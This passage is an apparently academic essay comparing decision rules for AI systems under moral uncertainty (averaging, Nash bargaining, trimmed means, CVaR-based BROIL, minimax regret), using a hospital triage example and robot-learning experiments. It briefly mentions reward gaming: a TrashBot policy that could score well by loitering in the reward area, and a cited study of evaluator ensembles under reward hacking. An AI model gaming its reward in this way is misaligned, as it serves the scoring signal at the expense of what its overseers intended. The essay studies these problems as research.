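Szabo and Modgil propose another way of adjusting credences, which causes more problems. They lower a theory's credence when the context makes its verdicts unreliable, for instance when a small robot has to forecast distant consequences, and they do this separately for each action. In one of their examples, the firefighting robot has a credence of 0.6 in a simple utilitarian theory and 0.4 in a mixed theory that uses rules where it can and calculation elsewhere. The utilitarian theory scores the insulin room 1 and the patient's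 room 0, while the mixed theory scores them 4 and 3, so both rank the insulin room higher. But only the mixed theory has a rule for the patient's room, so its credence rises to about 0.87 for that action alone. The averages are then 2.2 for the insulin room and 2.61 for the patient's room, and the robot chooses the patient's room even though both theories rank it lower.

Szabo and Modgil prove that averaging can pick an option that every theory ranks below an available alternative, under either of two natural ways of adjusting credences. They regard this as a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds in every group reverses in the pooled data, and they don't think it counts against adjusting for context. That is hard to accept here, because the robot scores one room mostly by one theory and the other room mostly by another, so the two averages don't measure the same thing.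 If its forecasts are poor, the natural response is to adjust the probabilities it gives to outcomes. Maximin has its faults, but it never picks an option that every theory ranks below an available alternative.

### Do moral mistakes average out?

A familiar argument for averaging appeals to the long run. Zhao gives a careful version in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. Suppose a disease has infected 1,000 people. One response has a 50% chance of saving them all and otherwise saves nobody, while the other is certain to save 400. Many people would choose the safe response. But if agencies around the world face 100 independent decisions of this kind, always choosing the risky response saves 50,000 people on average, while always choosing the safe one saves 40,000. The risky policy has only about a 3% chance of failing to save more people than the safe one.

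In a long series of independent choices, even if they aren't identical, the expected advantage of the better gambles grows in proportion to the number of choices, while the spread of the total grows only with the square root of that number. Zhao concludes that everyone except an extraordinarily risk-averse person would want the option with the higher expected value chosen every time. To extend this to a single decision, Zhao argues that an agent should choose the best long-term plan and stick to it, and that people should follow the rule they would want everyone to follow. The first of these arguments may not apply to someone near the end of life, who has few decisions left, as Zhao concedes, but it would apply to a triage system that makes thousands of decisions a day.

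None of this would persuade a strict follower of maximin, because the worst result of 100 gambles is still that nobody survives. A bigger problem for averaging across theories is that gambles on which moral theory is correct are not statistically independent. One hospital's bad luck with a treatment is little evidence about another's, but the correct moral theory is the same for all of them. If 100 hospital networks adopt full rollout, the total has a 60% chance of being 1,000, a 30% chance of being 800 and a 10% chance of being −4,000. Disaster is as likely as it is for one network, but 100 times larger.

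Zhao says in a footnote that, for this reason, the argument doesn't extend to moral uncertainty, and compares the situation to a hundred bets that all depend on one coin toss. The paper also excludes choices that break moral constraints, which would rule out full rollout if the rights theory is true. So the long run is a good reason to use expected values for uncertainty about the facts, as the hospital table already does for every return, but not to average the table's rows.

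### How much moral risk to accept

If the long run can't settle the matter, an averager has to defend neutrality towards moral risk directly. Dietrich and Jabarian (2018), in *Decision Under Normative Uncertainty*, show that the usual rule takes its attitude to factual risk from the theories, so it is cautious about uncertain outcomes if they are. But it is always neutral towards the risk of following the wrong theory. This is odd because, as a summary from the Paris School of Economics points out, the rule stays neutral even when a person is certain that the correct view is averse to risk.

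Dietrich and Jabarian give a conditional defence of an alternative, the impartial value theory, which takes its attitude to both kinds of risk from the theories. It still uses the credences, and it allows caution if the theories recommend it. In a later article with the same title, Dietrich and Jabarian (2021) show that "maximise expected value" is ambiguous, because an agent can average before or after the facts are settled, and the two versions can recommend different decisions. They agree in the hospital example because each theory's score is already an expected total of rewards.

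Greaves and Cotton-Barratt examine a rule with some caution built in. They imagine the theories bargaining over what the agent will do and borrow a solution from the mathematician John Nash. The agent picks the policy with the largest value of

Π (Vᵢ(π) − dᵢ)^Cᵢ,

where Cᵢ is the credence in theory *i* and dᵢ is its score at the disagreement point, the result if the bargaining fails. Taking logarithms turns the product into a credence-weighted average of log(Vᵢ − dᵢ). The logarithm rises steeply near zero and then flattens, so a theory that has gained little gets more attention than one that has gained a lot. Nash bargaining therefore falls somewhere between averaging and maximin, and it doesn't require a common unit for the theories' scores.

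This caution seems attractive when a donor can't decide whether animal suffering matters as much as human poverty. Plain averaging usually sends the whole budget to one cause, whereas Nash bargaining can favour a split, as many donors do. But Nash bargaining depends only on each theory's expected score. When the good done is proportional to the money spent, it therefore ranks a split no higher than tossing a suitably weighted coin and sending everything to the winner. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like to split their donations would accept the coin. The same criticism applies to maximin when it randomises between limited rollout and waiting, since it too treats a gamble between one-sided options as a compromise.

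Another of their examples shows that the result of Nash bargaining can depend on how a problem is divided up. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to homeless people or to work against human extinction. She has equal credence in two theories. The utilitarian theory favours killing by 1 point and the work against extinction by 19. The common-sense theory opposes killing by 19 points and favours giving to the homeless by 1. Under averaging, she should let the two die and fund the work against extinction, whether she takes the decisions together or separately. Nash bargaining gives the same answer if she takes them together, but if she takes them separately, she should toss a fair coin for each.

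Maximin does worse than averaging if Jenny takes the decisions one at a time. Suppose each theory scores the option it disfavours at 0. If she takes the decisions together, maximin agrees with averaging and gives each theory 19 points. If she takes them separately, maximin equalises the scores within each decision by giving almost all of the probability to the option favoured by the theory that cares less about that decision. Jenny then kills the one person with 95% probability and gives to the homeless with 95% probability, which leaves each theory with an expected 1.9 points. An AI system can avoid this by applying maximin once to its whole policy, as the linear program does, but not if it applies the rule separately to each request.

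Hänni and Popper find a related fault in Nash bargaining. If two options score (1, 0) and (0, 1) under two theories with equal credence, the rule mixes the options evenly, which maximizes a weighted average of the theories' scores only if the weights are equal. If the first option scores (2, 0) instead, the rule still mixes them evenly, but now the first theory must have half the weight of the second, so the weights again depend on the options.

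Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of averaging, because of the coin tosses and because bargaining's results depend on how an agent divides up its decisions. They think fanaticism is the strongest objection to their conclusion.

### Fanaticism

An average is fanatical when a theory with very little credence determines the result because its stakes are enormous. Baker (2024) gives an example in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*. An agent has a credence of 0.99999 in a moderate theory, which scores one option 10 and another 5. A theory with the remaining 0.00001 scores them 5 and 1,000,000. The averages are about 10 and 15, so the agent chooses the second option, following a theory that it thinks is almost certainly false.

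The same problem can arise in the hospital example. If the credence in patients' rights stays at 0.001 but all of that theory's scores are multiplied by 10,000, full rollout averages about −391 and limited rollout about −5, so the averager waits, just as maximin did. The enlarged theory is hard to dismiss because it ranks every option as the original does, and for the same reasons. As Baker argues, we therefore have little except raw intuition for deciding which of the two is right.

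Infinite stakes are a worse problem for averaging. Some theories forbid murder absolutely, and one natural way to represent this is to score murder at minus infinity. If an agent has some credence in a theory that gives an option infinite value and some in a theory that gives it infinite disvalue, the average is undefined. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, who defend averaging, admit that their rule fails in such cases unless someone finds a fix. Maximin has a similar problem, since it cannot rank the options if each scores minus infinity under some theory.

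An agent may sometimes be right to follow a less likely theory because its stakes are higher. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe someone who has 60% credence that eating meat is fine, 40% credence that it is as bad as cannibalism, and only a slight preference for the taste. Most people would follow the less likely view here and avoid meat. They are less comfortable with a person who thinks that insects almost certainly feel nothing, but devotes her life to reducing insect suffering because there are some 10 billion billion insects. Averaging across theories uses the same arithmetic in both cases, and it is hard to say where it stops being reasonable.

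MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that fanaticism is also a problem when we are uncertain about ordinary facts, as when a stranger promises astronomical rewards in exchange for your wallet. They argue that whatever solves the problem there will probably solve it for moral uncertainty too. Baker examines the proposed solutions and finds none that transfers easily.

One idea is to limit how much can be at stake. An agent can limit its own utility, but it can't limit every moral theory, because on some of them each additional happy or suffering person counts as much as the last. The agent could instead pass the theories' scores through a curve that levels off, such as 100·tanh(x/100), which stays between −100 and 100. This works in Baker's bare example, where the moderate option wins by about 9.97 to 5. But the curve also hides differences that ought to matter. If one theory with a credence of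 0.49 has 100,000 points at stake and another with a credence of 0.51 has 10,000, both come out at about 100, and the agent follows the second theory.

For negative values, once a violation is grave enough to be near the curve's lower limit, making it ten times graver barely lowers its value. This should worry anyone drawn to maximin, because the agent avoids fanaticism about terrible wrongs by becoming willing to gamble with them. An agent that is unsure whether to use the curve also has to weigh the curved and uncurved methods somehow. If it averages over them, the uncurved method reintroduces the enormous stakes.

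Another suggestion is to ignore theories that we know to be false, even if we can't reduce our credence in them to zero. This may deal with the case of the stranger and the wallet, but Baker doubts that anyone knows that all absolute prohibitions are false, or that all enlarged copies of ordinary theories are. A third suggestion is to rescale the theories so that each has the same spread of scores. This removes enormous stakes, but it also removes real differences in stakes. A theory that requires us to give most of our income to the poor gets no more influence than one that mildly recommends bowling.

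### Trimming the extremes

Szabo, Such and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism*, modify the average itself. They call a rule *k*-fanatical if, for any initial theories and actions, adding theories with a total credence of at most *k* can override the original ones and determine the ranking. They prove that both averaging and maximin are *k*-fanatical for every *k* above zero. Only a pessimistic theory can take over a minimum, but an optimistic one can take over an average by promising huge benefits. Supporters of averaging who criticize maximin for ignoring credence therefore face a version of the same problem, although under averaging a less credible theory needs higher stakes to win.

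Their remedies come from statistics, where people have long known that a few extreme values can distort a mean. The trimmed mean sorts the theories' scores for each option, removes a chosen amount of credence from the bottom and the same amount from the top, and averages the rest. With a threshold of 10% at each end, no group of theories with 10% of the credence or less can take over in the way the definition describes, though a larger group can. The weighted median takes the score in the middle, with half the credence on either side, so no group with less than half the credence can take it over.

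In the hospital example, both remedies choose full rollout. A 10% trim removes the score of −40, and the median scores are 10 for full rollout, 5 for limited rollout and 0 for waiting. Both would still choose full rollout if the rights theory scored it at −40 million. Trimming discards the scores that determine maximin's choice, and it does so because they are extreme and have little credence, whether or not the warning is correct.

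The threshold also matters a great deal. Suppose the rights theory scores full rollout at −400. With a threshold of 9%, the theory stays in, full rollout averages −31.6, and the system rejects it. With a threshold of 10%, the theory drops out and full rollout wins easily. The median needs no threshold, but Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that any theory with more than half the credence then decides the outcome, whatever is at stake under the others. They suspect that a moderate amount of trimming is the best compromise.

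## The case for guarding against only the worst part of the distribution

Bayesian robust optimization focuses on the low scores that trimming discards. The agent still uses its credences, as an agent that averages over objectives does, but it gives extra weight to the objectives under which its policy does badly.

Brown and colleagues developed this idea in 2020 as a method called BROIL, for robots that learn from demonstrations. They wanted the degree of caution to be adjustable, because a car that meets an unknown object on the road should slow down or change lanes, whereas a robot vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar floor pattern can usually carry on. They also wanted to avoid too much caution, and give the example of a driverless car that never merges onto a busy highway because it plans only for unlikely accidents.

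### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

The method needs a number that describes the bad end of a distribution, and finance offers two. Value at risk (VaR) is the score that a policy reaches or beats with a chosen probability α, usually 90% or more:

VaR = the largest x for which the probability of scoring at least x is at least α.

Probability here means credence, because the only uncertainty is about which objective is right. In the hospital example with α = 0.9, full rollout has a VaR of 8, since it scores 8 or more under theories with 90% of the credence. Limited rollout has a VaR of 4 and waiting has a VaR of 0, so an agent that maximised VaR would choose full rollout. Like the weighted median, VaR does not depend on how bad the scores below its cut-off are, so it is a poor rule for guarding against rare catastrophes.

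VaR can also penalize hedging. Suppose scheme A scores −40 under one theory, scheme B scores −40 under another, and each scores 10 under every other theory. The two theories that give a −40 have a credence of 8% each. VaR at 90% ignores the worst 10% of the distribution, so it gives each scheme 10. If the agent tosses a coin between the schemes, its expected score is −15 under both of those theories. Together they have 16% of the credence, so VaR drops to −15, even though the coin toss has raised the worst score from −40.

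This also makes VaR hard to optimise. When a mixture of two good policies can be bad, a computer can't reliably find the best policy by making small improvements. Finding the policy with the highest VaR under uncertain rewards is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average score over the worst 1 − α fraction of the probability distribution. In the two-scheme example, the worst 10% averages −30 for either scheme and −15 for the coin toss, so hedging with the coin toss improves CVaR.

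A common definition of CVaR is the average of all scores at or below VaR. That works for smooth distributions but not for a handful of theories. For full rollout with α = 0.9, it would average the scores of 8 and −40 over the 40% of credence behind them and give −4, which describes the worst 40% rather than the worst 10%. Brown and colleagues therefore use a formula that works for any distribution:

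CVaR = max over σ of [ σ − (1/(1 − α))·Σ Cᵢ·max(0, σ − Vᵢ) ].

The number σ is a trial threshold. The formula subtracts from σ the average shortfall below it, multiplied by 1/(1 − α), and the CVaR is the highest result over all thresholds. For full rollout and the worst 20%, 1/(1 − α) is 5. With σ = 8, only the rights theory falls short, by 48 points, and the result is 8 − 5 × 0.1 × 48 = −16. Other thresholds give less (σ = 10 gives −18), so the CVaR is −16. This equals the average score over the worst 20%, half of which belongs to the rights theory at −40 and half to the priority theory at 8.

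| | Average | Worst 20% | Worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rollout | 4.4 | −16 | −40 |
| Limited rollout | 4.1 | 1.5 | −1 |
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When the tail is 10% or less, the rights theory fills it, and CVaR is the lowest score, as in maximin. Once the tail is larger than 12.5%, it contains enough of the priority theory for limited rollout to beat waiting.

### Blending the average with the tail

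BROIL picks the policy with the highest value of

λ·(expected score) + (1 − λ)·CVaR,

where λ lies between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the agent averages, and at λ = 0 it looks only at the tail.

With the worst 10% of the distribution, full rollout is worth 44.4λ − 40 to the hospital system, limited rollout is worth 5.1λ − 1, and waiting is worth 0. Waiting is best when λ is below about 0.196, limited rollout is best between about 0.196 and 0.992, and full rollout is best above that. Limited rollout is therefore the best option for most values of λ, although it was not the best option under either averaging or maximin.

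*Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that CVaR equals the expected value under a worst-case reweighting of the distribution by an adversary with a limited budget. For moral theories, this budget means that no theory's weight may exceed its credence divided by 1 − α. If CVaR covers the worst 10%, the adversary can multiply a credence by up to ten, which is enough to raise patients' rights from 0.1 to 1. Blending in the average lowers that weight to about 82% at the first threshold, λ = 0.196, and about 10.7% at the second, λ = 0.992. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule gave the same limits when the designers could agree only on a range of credences. The choice of λ and α thus determines how far the weight on a harsh theory may rise above its credence.

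Since BROIL is a version of that rule, it also violates independence. With λ = 0.1, the system waits in the original problem but prefers limited rollout when the court case is pending, as it did under maximin. When λ is above 0.196, the reversal disappears from this example, though one can construct other examples where it occurs.

In return, the rule's verdict depends on how plausible each theory is. If the credence in patients' rights drops to 0.001, the worst 10% consists almost entirely of the priority theory. The average over that 10% is about 7.5 for full rollout and 4 for limited rollout, so full rollout wins at every λ. This answers the averagers' first complaint about maximin fairly well.

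Guarding against only the worst part of the distribution doesn't solve fanaticism, and it makes the problem worse for theories that predict vast harms. If the credence in the rights theory stays at 0.001 and all its scores are scaled up, an averager starts to wait when they are about 4,700 times larger, but an agent that looks only at the worst 10% starts at about 400 times. At λ = 0, a theory that predicts vast benefits has no influence unless its score falls in the tail. At any higher λ, those benefits count through the average, and large enough ones can still determine the choice.

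### The linear program

BROIL's program resembles the one for maximin, with the same visitation frequencies u(s, a):

maximise λ·Σ Cᵢ·Vᵢ + (1 − λ)·(σ − (1/(1 − α))·Σ Cᵢ·zᵢ), subject to

- Vᵢ = Σ u(s, a)·rᵢ(s, a), for every candidate *i*;
- zᵢ ≥ σ − Vᵢ and zᵢ ≥ 0, for every candidate *i*;
- the frequencies are non-negative and satisfy the same flow condition as before.

The new variable zᵢ is the shortfall of candidate *i* below the threshold σ. Unlike the maximin program, which lets no candidate's score fall below the floor B, this program allows scores below σ but penalizes each shortfall in proportion to the candidate's credence. Because these penalties lower the total, the solver keeps each shortfall as small as the constraints allow, and the program stays linear. Solving it on a grid with 3,600 states took about two minutes on an ordinary laptop.

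The program takes the credences as given. They might come from experience with similar tasks, from a reward function that a designer wrote and the agent treats as evidence, or from demonstrations. For demonstrations, Brown and colleagues use Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which gives a reward function more probability if the demonstrator's actions look good under it, while allowing for occasional mistakes. This produces a large sample of reward functions, each with equal probability.

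Their first experiment has no demonstrator. A factory's machines pass through four stages of ageing, and at each stage the agent either replaces parts or does nothing. Doing nothing is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, and that chance grows as the machine ages. The researchers drew 2,000 reward functions from their assumed distribution and set α to 0.99, so the tail held the worst 20. The averaging policy never replaced parts. At λ = 0, the policy always replaced parts in the last stage and sometimes did so in the two stages before it. Intermediate values of λ greatly improved results in the tail while slightly worsening the average.

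In the second experiment, the agent sees one demonstration on a small grid of white and red cells whose rewards it doesn't know. The demonstrator walks to the exit over white cells, which suggests that red is worse but doesn't show by how much. The demonstrator never visits the top right, where the shortest way out crosses red. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior (the distribution after seeing the demonstration) and guarded against the worst 5%.

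The averaging policy took the short cut. The policy that optimized only for the tail also took it, through a single red cell, because white cells probably carry a penalty too, which adds up over a long detour. A version that measured its gains against the demonstrator's score avoided red cells entirely at λ = 0. Syed and colleagues' maximin program also avoided them, but its strong emphasis on matching the demonstrator made it move partly at random, so it could take a long time to leave. Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, a standard risk-neutral method, was also highly random and sometimes moved away from the exit.

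Both versions of BROIL clearly outperformed the two rivals across the 2,000 sampled reward functions. But BROIL had optimised for that same distribution, and there was no true reward to check against. The maximin program was also at a disadvantage. Its original form requires the designer to know which features are good and which are bad. Brown and colleagues dropped that requirement to make the comparison possible, so the program's adversary could pick reward functions that contradict the demonstration. The experiment supports using the available evidence about the candidates. It is weaker evidence against maximin over a carefully chosen set, and reward functions over coloured cells are very different from moral theories.

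### Learning the policy by trial and error

The linear program needs a list of every state and the probability of every transition. A robot arm has neither. Javed, Brown and colleagues (2021), in *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, removed this requirement with a method called PG-BROIL, which improves a policy by repeated trials:

1. The agent runs its current policy several times and records what happens. Each run is a rollout.
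2. It scores every rollout under every candidate objective, and averages the scores to estimate each Vᵢ.
3. It tries each Vᵢ as the threshold σ in the CVaR formula and keeps the one that gives the highest value.
4. It gives each candidate the weight Cᵢ·λ, and adds Cᵢ·(1 − λ)/(1 − α) if the candidate's score is at or below the threshold.
5. It changes the policy slightly, so that actions which did well under the weighted candidates become more likely, and starts again.

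Suppose the hospital system is using full rollout, with λ = 0.5 and the worst 10%. At a threshold of −40, the weights are 0.3 for welfare, 0.15 for priority to the worst off and 0.55 for patients' rights, so the system adjusts its policy as if it had 55% credence in the rights theory. As the policy improves on rights, other candidates may fall into the worst 10% and take over the extra weight. Scoring each trial under many objectives takes more computation but no more trials, and trials usually take the most resources.

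Step 4 works better for thousands of small samples than for a few theories with large credences. When the tail is the worst 20%, the threshold for full rollout is 8, and the priority theory gets the bonus on its whole credence of 0.3, though only a third of that credence lies in the tail. Anyone using the method for moral theories would have to correct this.

Javed and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with a known distribution over rewards. In one, a simulated point has to reach a goal and can take a shortcut through a grey area. Crossing the area brings a small bonus on average, but there is a 5% chance that it carries a penalty of 500. The point went straight through with a high λ and went around with a low λ. But λ = 0, which optimizes only the tail, did worse than λ = 0.2 on both the average and the tail. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, because the agent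 learns only from the few objectives that happen to be in the tail. An exact solver wouldn't have this problem, but a system that learns by trial may need some weight on the average even if its designers care only about disasters.

The most striking result comes from TrashBot, a simulated robot that should pick up rubbish in a white area and stay out of the grey border around it. It learned from three pairs of demonstrations, and a person judged which was better in each pair. PG-BROIL averaged 8.4 pieces of rubbish per episode over 10 random seeds. A method that optimised the average of the same sampled reward functions collected 1.6, and the best of the other methods collected 3.4.

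The demonstrations did not show whether the person valued picking up rubbish or merely being in the white area. The average reward function gave the two about equal weight, so a robot could do well by loitering there. Some of the sampled reward functions penalised time in the white area, and loitering scored badly under those, so caution about the objective led the robot to collect rubbish rather than loiter. The effect on safety is less clear. In the main comparison, PG-BROIL spent 0.1 steps per episode in the grey border, against 1.2 for the averaging method, but in another comparison in the paper's appendix it spent 2.0.

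In a second task, a robot arm learned to reach a target from five preferences, none of which involved a region of unknown value. The researchers then placed targets so that this region was sometimes in the way. PG-BROIL spent 1.7 steps per episode in the region, compared with 13.5 for the averaging method, and both spent about the same time on target. On the Atari game Boxing, with three preferences, PG-BROIL landed 23.9 more punches than it received, while no other method averaged a margin above 1.7. Both results come from three seeds and vary widely between episodes.

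These gains are real, but they are weaker evidence for CVaR than they seem, because the CVaR term in both experiments was just the lowest score. TrashBot used only 20 sampled reward functions and a 5% tail, so the tail contained one sample. In the task with the grey area, the tail was 4% and every candidate had a probability of at least 5%, so the tail included only the worst candidate. Both experiments therefore tested a blend of averaging and maximin.

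Choosing λ is a bigger problem. For TrashBot and Boxing, Javed and colleagues report the λ that worked best, which was 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. A researcher can find that value by counting rubbish or punches. A hospital has no agreed ethics score for tuning λ. BROIL would help its board by showing what each setting of λ and α would lead to, but the board would have to choose both by judgement. In these experiments, λ made almost no difference when α was 0.8 or less.

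### From robots to language models

Later researchers have applied the idea to language models, where a reward model (a network that predicts how people would rate an answer) serves as the objective. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (2024) combines the ordinary predicted reward with the worst case over a group of reward models, and reports better results than standard training on several benchmarks.

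The various ways of being cautious turn out to be closely related. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive several of them from one formula for the value of an uncertain reward:

−β·log( expected value of e^(−r/β) ).

Entropic risk gives the average when β is very large and the minimum when β is near zero. In the hospital example with β = 10, full rollout scores about −17.6, limited rollout 3.9 and waiting 0. The formula has no sharp cutoff where the tail begins. Javed and colleagues tried it in place of CVaR and found similar behaviour.

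A common shortcut subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that this is exact only for bell-shaped distributions and can otherwise be too pessimistic. With β = 1, the shortcut gives full rollout a value of about −105, even though full rollout scores no lower than −40 under any theory. They suggest CVaR as the more robust choice for heavy-tailed distributions, which theories with extreme stakes produce.

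Other recent papers use CVaR for a different kind of risk. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes training that improves the worst fraction of a model's sampled answers, all judged by one reward model. *Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (2026) uses the same blend of average and CVaR as BROIL, but applies it to the random outputs of an image-generating model. These methods guard against poor random outcomes, as judged by a known standard. In the hospital example, they would protect the patients for whom the scheme happens to go wrong, but would not address the possibility that the scheme's standard of success is mistaken.

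Limiting the adversary does not require CVaR. Lee, Cho and Park (2026), in *Which Preferences to Train On?*, train a language model that reads the desired mix of objectives in its prompt, such as 80% harmless and 20% helpful. During training, an adversary shifts probability towards the mixes that the model handles worst, but it must keep some probability on all the others. On most tasks this gave better trade-offs than the alternatives, and it took about nine hours of GPU computation, less than half of what any alternative needed. However, the user states the mix, so the model never has to act without knowing how much each objective matters.

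### Where the tail begins

Unlike maximin, all of these rules need probabilities, though not always precise ones. In the hospital example with λ = 0.5 and the worst 10%, limited rollout is best for any credence in patients' rights between about 2% and 65%. Under averaging, a change of less than one percentage point reversed the choice. I think this is the best argument for BROIL for people who know their credences only roughly.

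Rough figures are less adequate for theories with very small credences and very high stakes, because the rule multiplies errors in the tail. If a theory is given a credence of 1% when it should have 0.1%, its weight is overstated by nine percentage points at λ = 0 and α = 0.9. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), which penalises uncertain rewards in language models, lists a similar limitation, that its method needs reasonably accurate estimates of how uncertain each reward is.

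*Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to a posterior over rewards and transitions. As a robot's observations narrow such a posterior, its tail moves closer to its average and the robot becomes less cautious. Moral theories don't produce observable rewards, so an agent might always stay cautious about them, or might become less cautious for bad reasons.

Sometimes data cannot, even in principle, determine which reward function is right. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) considers feedback that fits several reward functions equally well, and optimises for the worst case among them. A Bayesian can still assign probabilities to these functions, but their relative probabilities come entirely from the prior. For example, feedback on every case discussed so far could not distinguish between two theories of patients' rights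 that agree on those cases but disagree about a new kind of treatment.

Designers cannot reliably estimate the size of the tail from disagreement among a panel of ethicists or AI judges, because the judges may share an error. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal such an error. Correlated errors also limit the benefit of adding judges. If the errors of ten equally reliable judges have an average correlation of 0.5, their mean score is about as reliable as that of two independent judges. A panel trained in the same tradition could wrongly agree that a theory deserves almost no credence, and BROIL would then give almost no weight to a policy's low score under that theory.

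## The case for minimising regret

Maximin and BROIL are both based on how low a policy's score can fall. Minimax regret is based on how far the score falls short of the best available under the same theory, so a low score counts against a policy only if another policy would have done better by that theory. Like maximin, the rule needs no credences, but it doesn't leave the hospital system waiting.

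The regret of a policy π under candidate objective *i* is its shortfall from the best policy for that objective:

regretᵢ(π) = [ max over π′ of Vᵢ(π′) ] − Vᵢ(π).

A policy's maximum regret is its largest shortfall across the candidate set, and minimax regret picks the policy whose maximum regret is smallest. In the hospital example, the best available scores are 10 for welfare, 8 for priority to the worst off and 0 for patients' rights, which gives these regrets:

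| Theory | Full rollout | Limited rollout | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Priority to the worst off | 0 | 4 | 8 |
| Patients' rights | 40 | 1 | 0 |
| Maximum regret | 40 | 5 | 10 |

Minimising regret leads to limited rollout, whereas averaging led to full rollout and maximin led to waiting. Waiting gives up all the welfare the scheme could have added, a loss that maximin does not measure.

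The rule guarantees a limit on how much better any other policy could do, as Regan and Boutilier (2012) explain in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. If a policy's maximum regret is 5, no other policy can beat it by more than 5 points, whichever candidate is right. Like maximin's floor, this guarantee covers blends of the candidates but not theories the designers left out, and it depends on the theories sharing a scale.

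### A theory that condemns everything

Minimax regret goes back to a 1951 paper by the statistician Leonard Savage, and planners use it when they can't agree on probabilities. In *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, Anderson and Zachary (2022) describe how Britain's National Grid applies it each year, as "least worst regret", to decide which parts of the electricity network to reinforce. Anderson and Zachary prefer it to a plain worst-case rule when one scenario is a disaster whatever the planners do, because the worst-case rule would then base the whole decision on tiny differences between the options in that scenario.

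Moral theories can produce the same problem. Suppose the hospital's designers add a fourth theory, under which the hospitals are wrong to make a profit and the triage scheme hardly matters. It scores full rollout at −50, waiting at −50.1 and limited rollout at −50.2. These are now the lowest scores for all three options, so maximin picks full rollout, which beats waiting by only 0.1 and overrides the patients' refusals. The fourth theory's regrets are only 0, 0.1 and 0.2, so minimax regret still picks limited rollout.

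Anderson and Zachary also ran a small test with three options and two equally likely scenarios, drawing every cost at random between 0 and 1. The average cost was about 0.343 under the plain worst-case rule and about 0.329 under minimax regret. The lowest possible average was 0.325, achieved by minimising expected cost with the knowledge that the scenarios were equally likely. The test isn't evidence about ethics, but it suggests that in ordinary cases minimax regret raises the average cost less than the plain worst-case rule does.

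### Should a moral agent randomise?

A lottery between full and limited rollout has a slightly lower maximum regret than limited rollout alone. If the system chooses full rollout with probability *p*, its regret is 5(1 − p) under the welfare theory and 1 + 39p under the rights theory. Its maximum regret is lowest at p = 1/11, where both values are about 4.55. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020), in *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, note that such hedging generally requires random policies.

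Many people would object to an agent that decides at random whether to override refusals. Kolker and colleagues leave random policies out of their planner, partly because randomness is arguably unacceptable in ethical decisions. Lotteries can be fair when several people have equal claims to one bed, but this lottery hedges between theories rather than sharing something out among patients, and the harm falls on those whose refusals the system overrides. If the lottery selects full rollout and the rights theory is correct, the regret is 40, even though the maximum expected regret is only 4.55. Forbidding lotteries here raises that maximum only to 5, so designers who dislike them can avoid them with little added regret. In other problems the increase could be much larger.

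Lim and Park (2026) explain in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* that a minimax regret policy, like a maximin policy, is also the best policy on average for some least favourable set of weights. For the lottery, these weights are about 88.6% on welfare and 11.4% on patients' rights. The weight on rights is far closer to the designers' credence of 10% than maximin's 80% or more, but this is a coincidence. If full rollout scored −400 under the rights theory, that theory's implied weight would fall to about 1.2%.

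Lim and Park are mainly concerned with what happens when evidence arrives. They discuss a medical trial, first described by the economist Jörg Stoye, in which a fair coin decides which of two treatments each patient gets. Suppose the old treatment works for 550 of 1,000 patients and the new one for 99 of 100. The minimax regret rule, fixed before the trial, subtracts half the number of patients in each group from the number of successes and chooses the treatment with the higher result. The old treatment scores 50 and the new one 49, so the rule chooses the old treatment.

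Almost any doctor would abandon the plan at this point. Lim and Park prove that it can be justified only by weights under which the success rates are certain to differ by about 2.3 percentage points, when the trial suggests a difference of 44. A fair coin would practically never split the patients so unevenly, but in simulations they also find milder conflicts with standard tests, especially when success rates are near 0 or 1. A hospital system that fixed its policy before hearing from an ethics panel could have the same problem. Their proposed remedy requires the agent to say in advance how likely each possible body of evidence is, which brings back some of the probabilities that minimising regret was supposed to avoid.

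### Computing the policy

With a short list of theories, minimax regret is about as easy to compute as maximin. The designers find the best score for each theory, which is an ordinary planning problem, and subtract it from every policy's score under that theory. They then solve the maximin linear program with the adjusted scores.

Regan and Boutilier, who first presented their method in 2009, deal with a harder case. The designers can't list the candidate objectives and know only that the right one lies in a convex set, for example because each reward has an upper and a lower bound. It is enough to check the corners of this set, but there are far too many of them. A small problem with 10 states and 5 actions has 50 rewards, and so about a quadrillion corners. The method therefore looks for the few that matter:

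1. A master linear program finds the visitation frequencies with the smallest maximum regret against a short list of challenges. Each challenge pairs an objective with a rival policy.
2. An adversary takes the resulting policy and searches the whole set for the objective and rival policy that give it the most regret.
3. If that regret is no higher than the master program's figure, the policy is optimal. Otherwise the new challenge joins the list and the master program runs again.

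The adversary's search takes the most computation because it multiplies two unknowns, the rewards and the rival's frequencies. Regan and Boutilier turn it into a mixed-integer program, in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each pair of state and action has a variable that is 1 if the rival takes that action in that state and 0 otherwise.

In the hospital example, the master program might start with full rollout. The adversary then picks the rights theory and waiting, which gives a regret of 40. The master program switches to waiting, and the adversary picks the welfare theory and full rollout, for a regret of 10. With both challenges on the list, the master program selects the lottery, which has a maximum regret of 4.55. The adversary can't find a challenge that gives a higher regret, so the search stops without adding the priority theory to the list.

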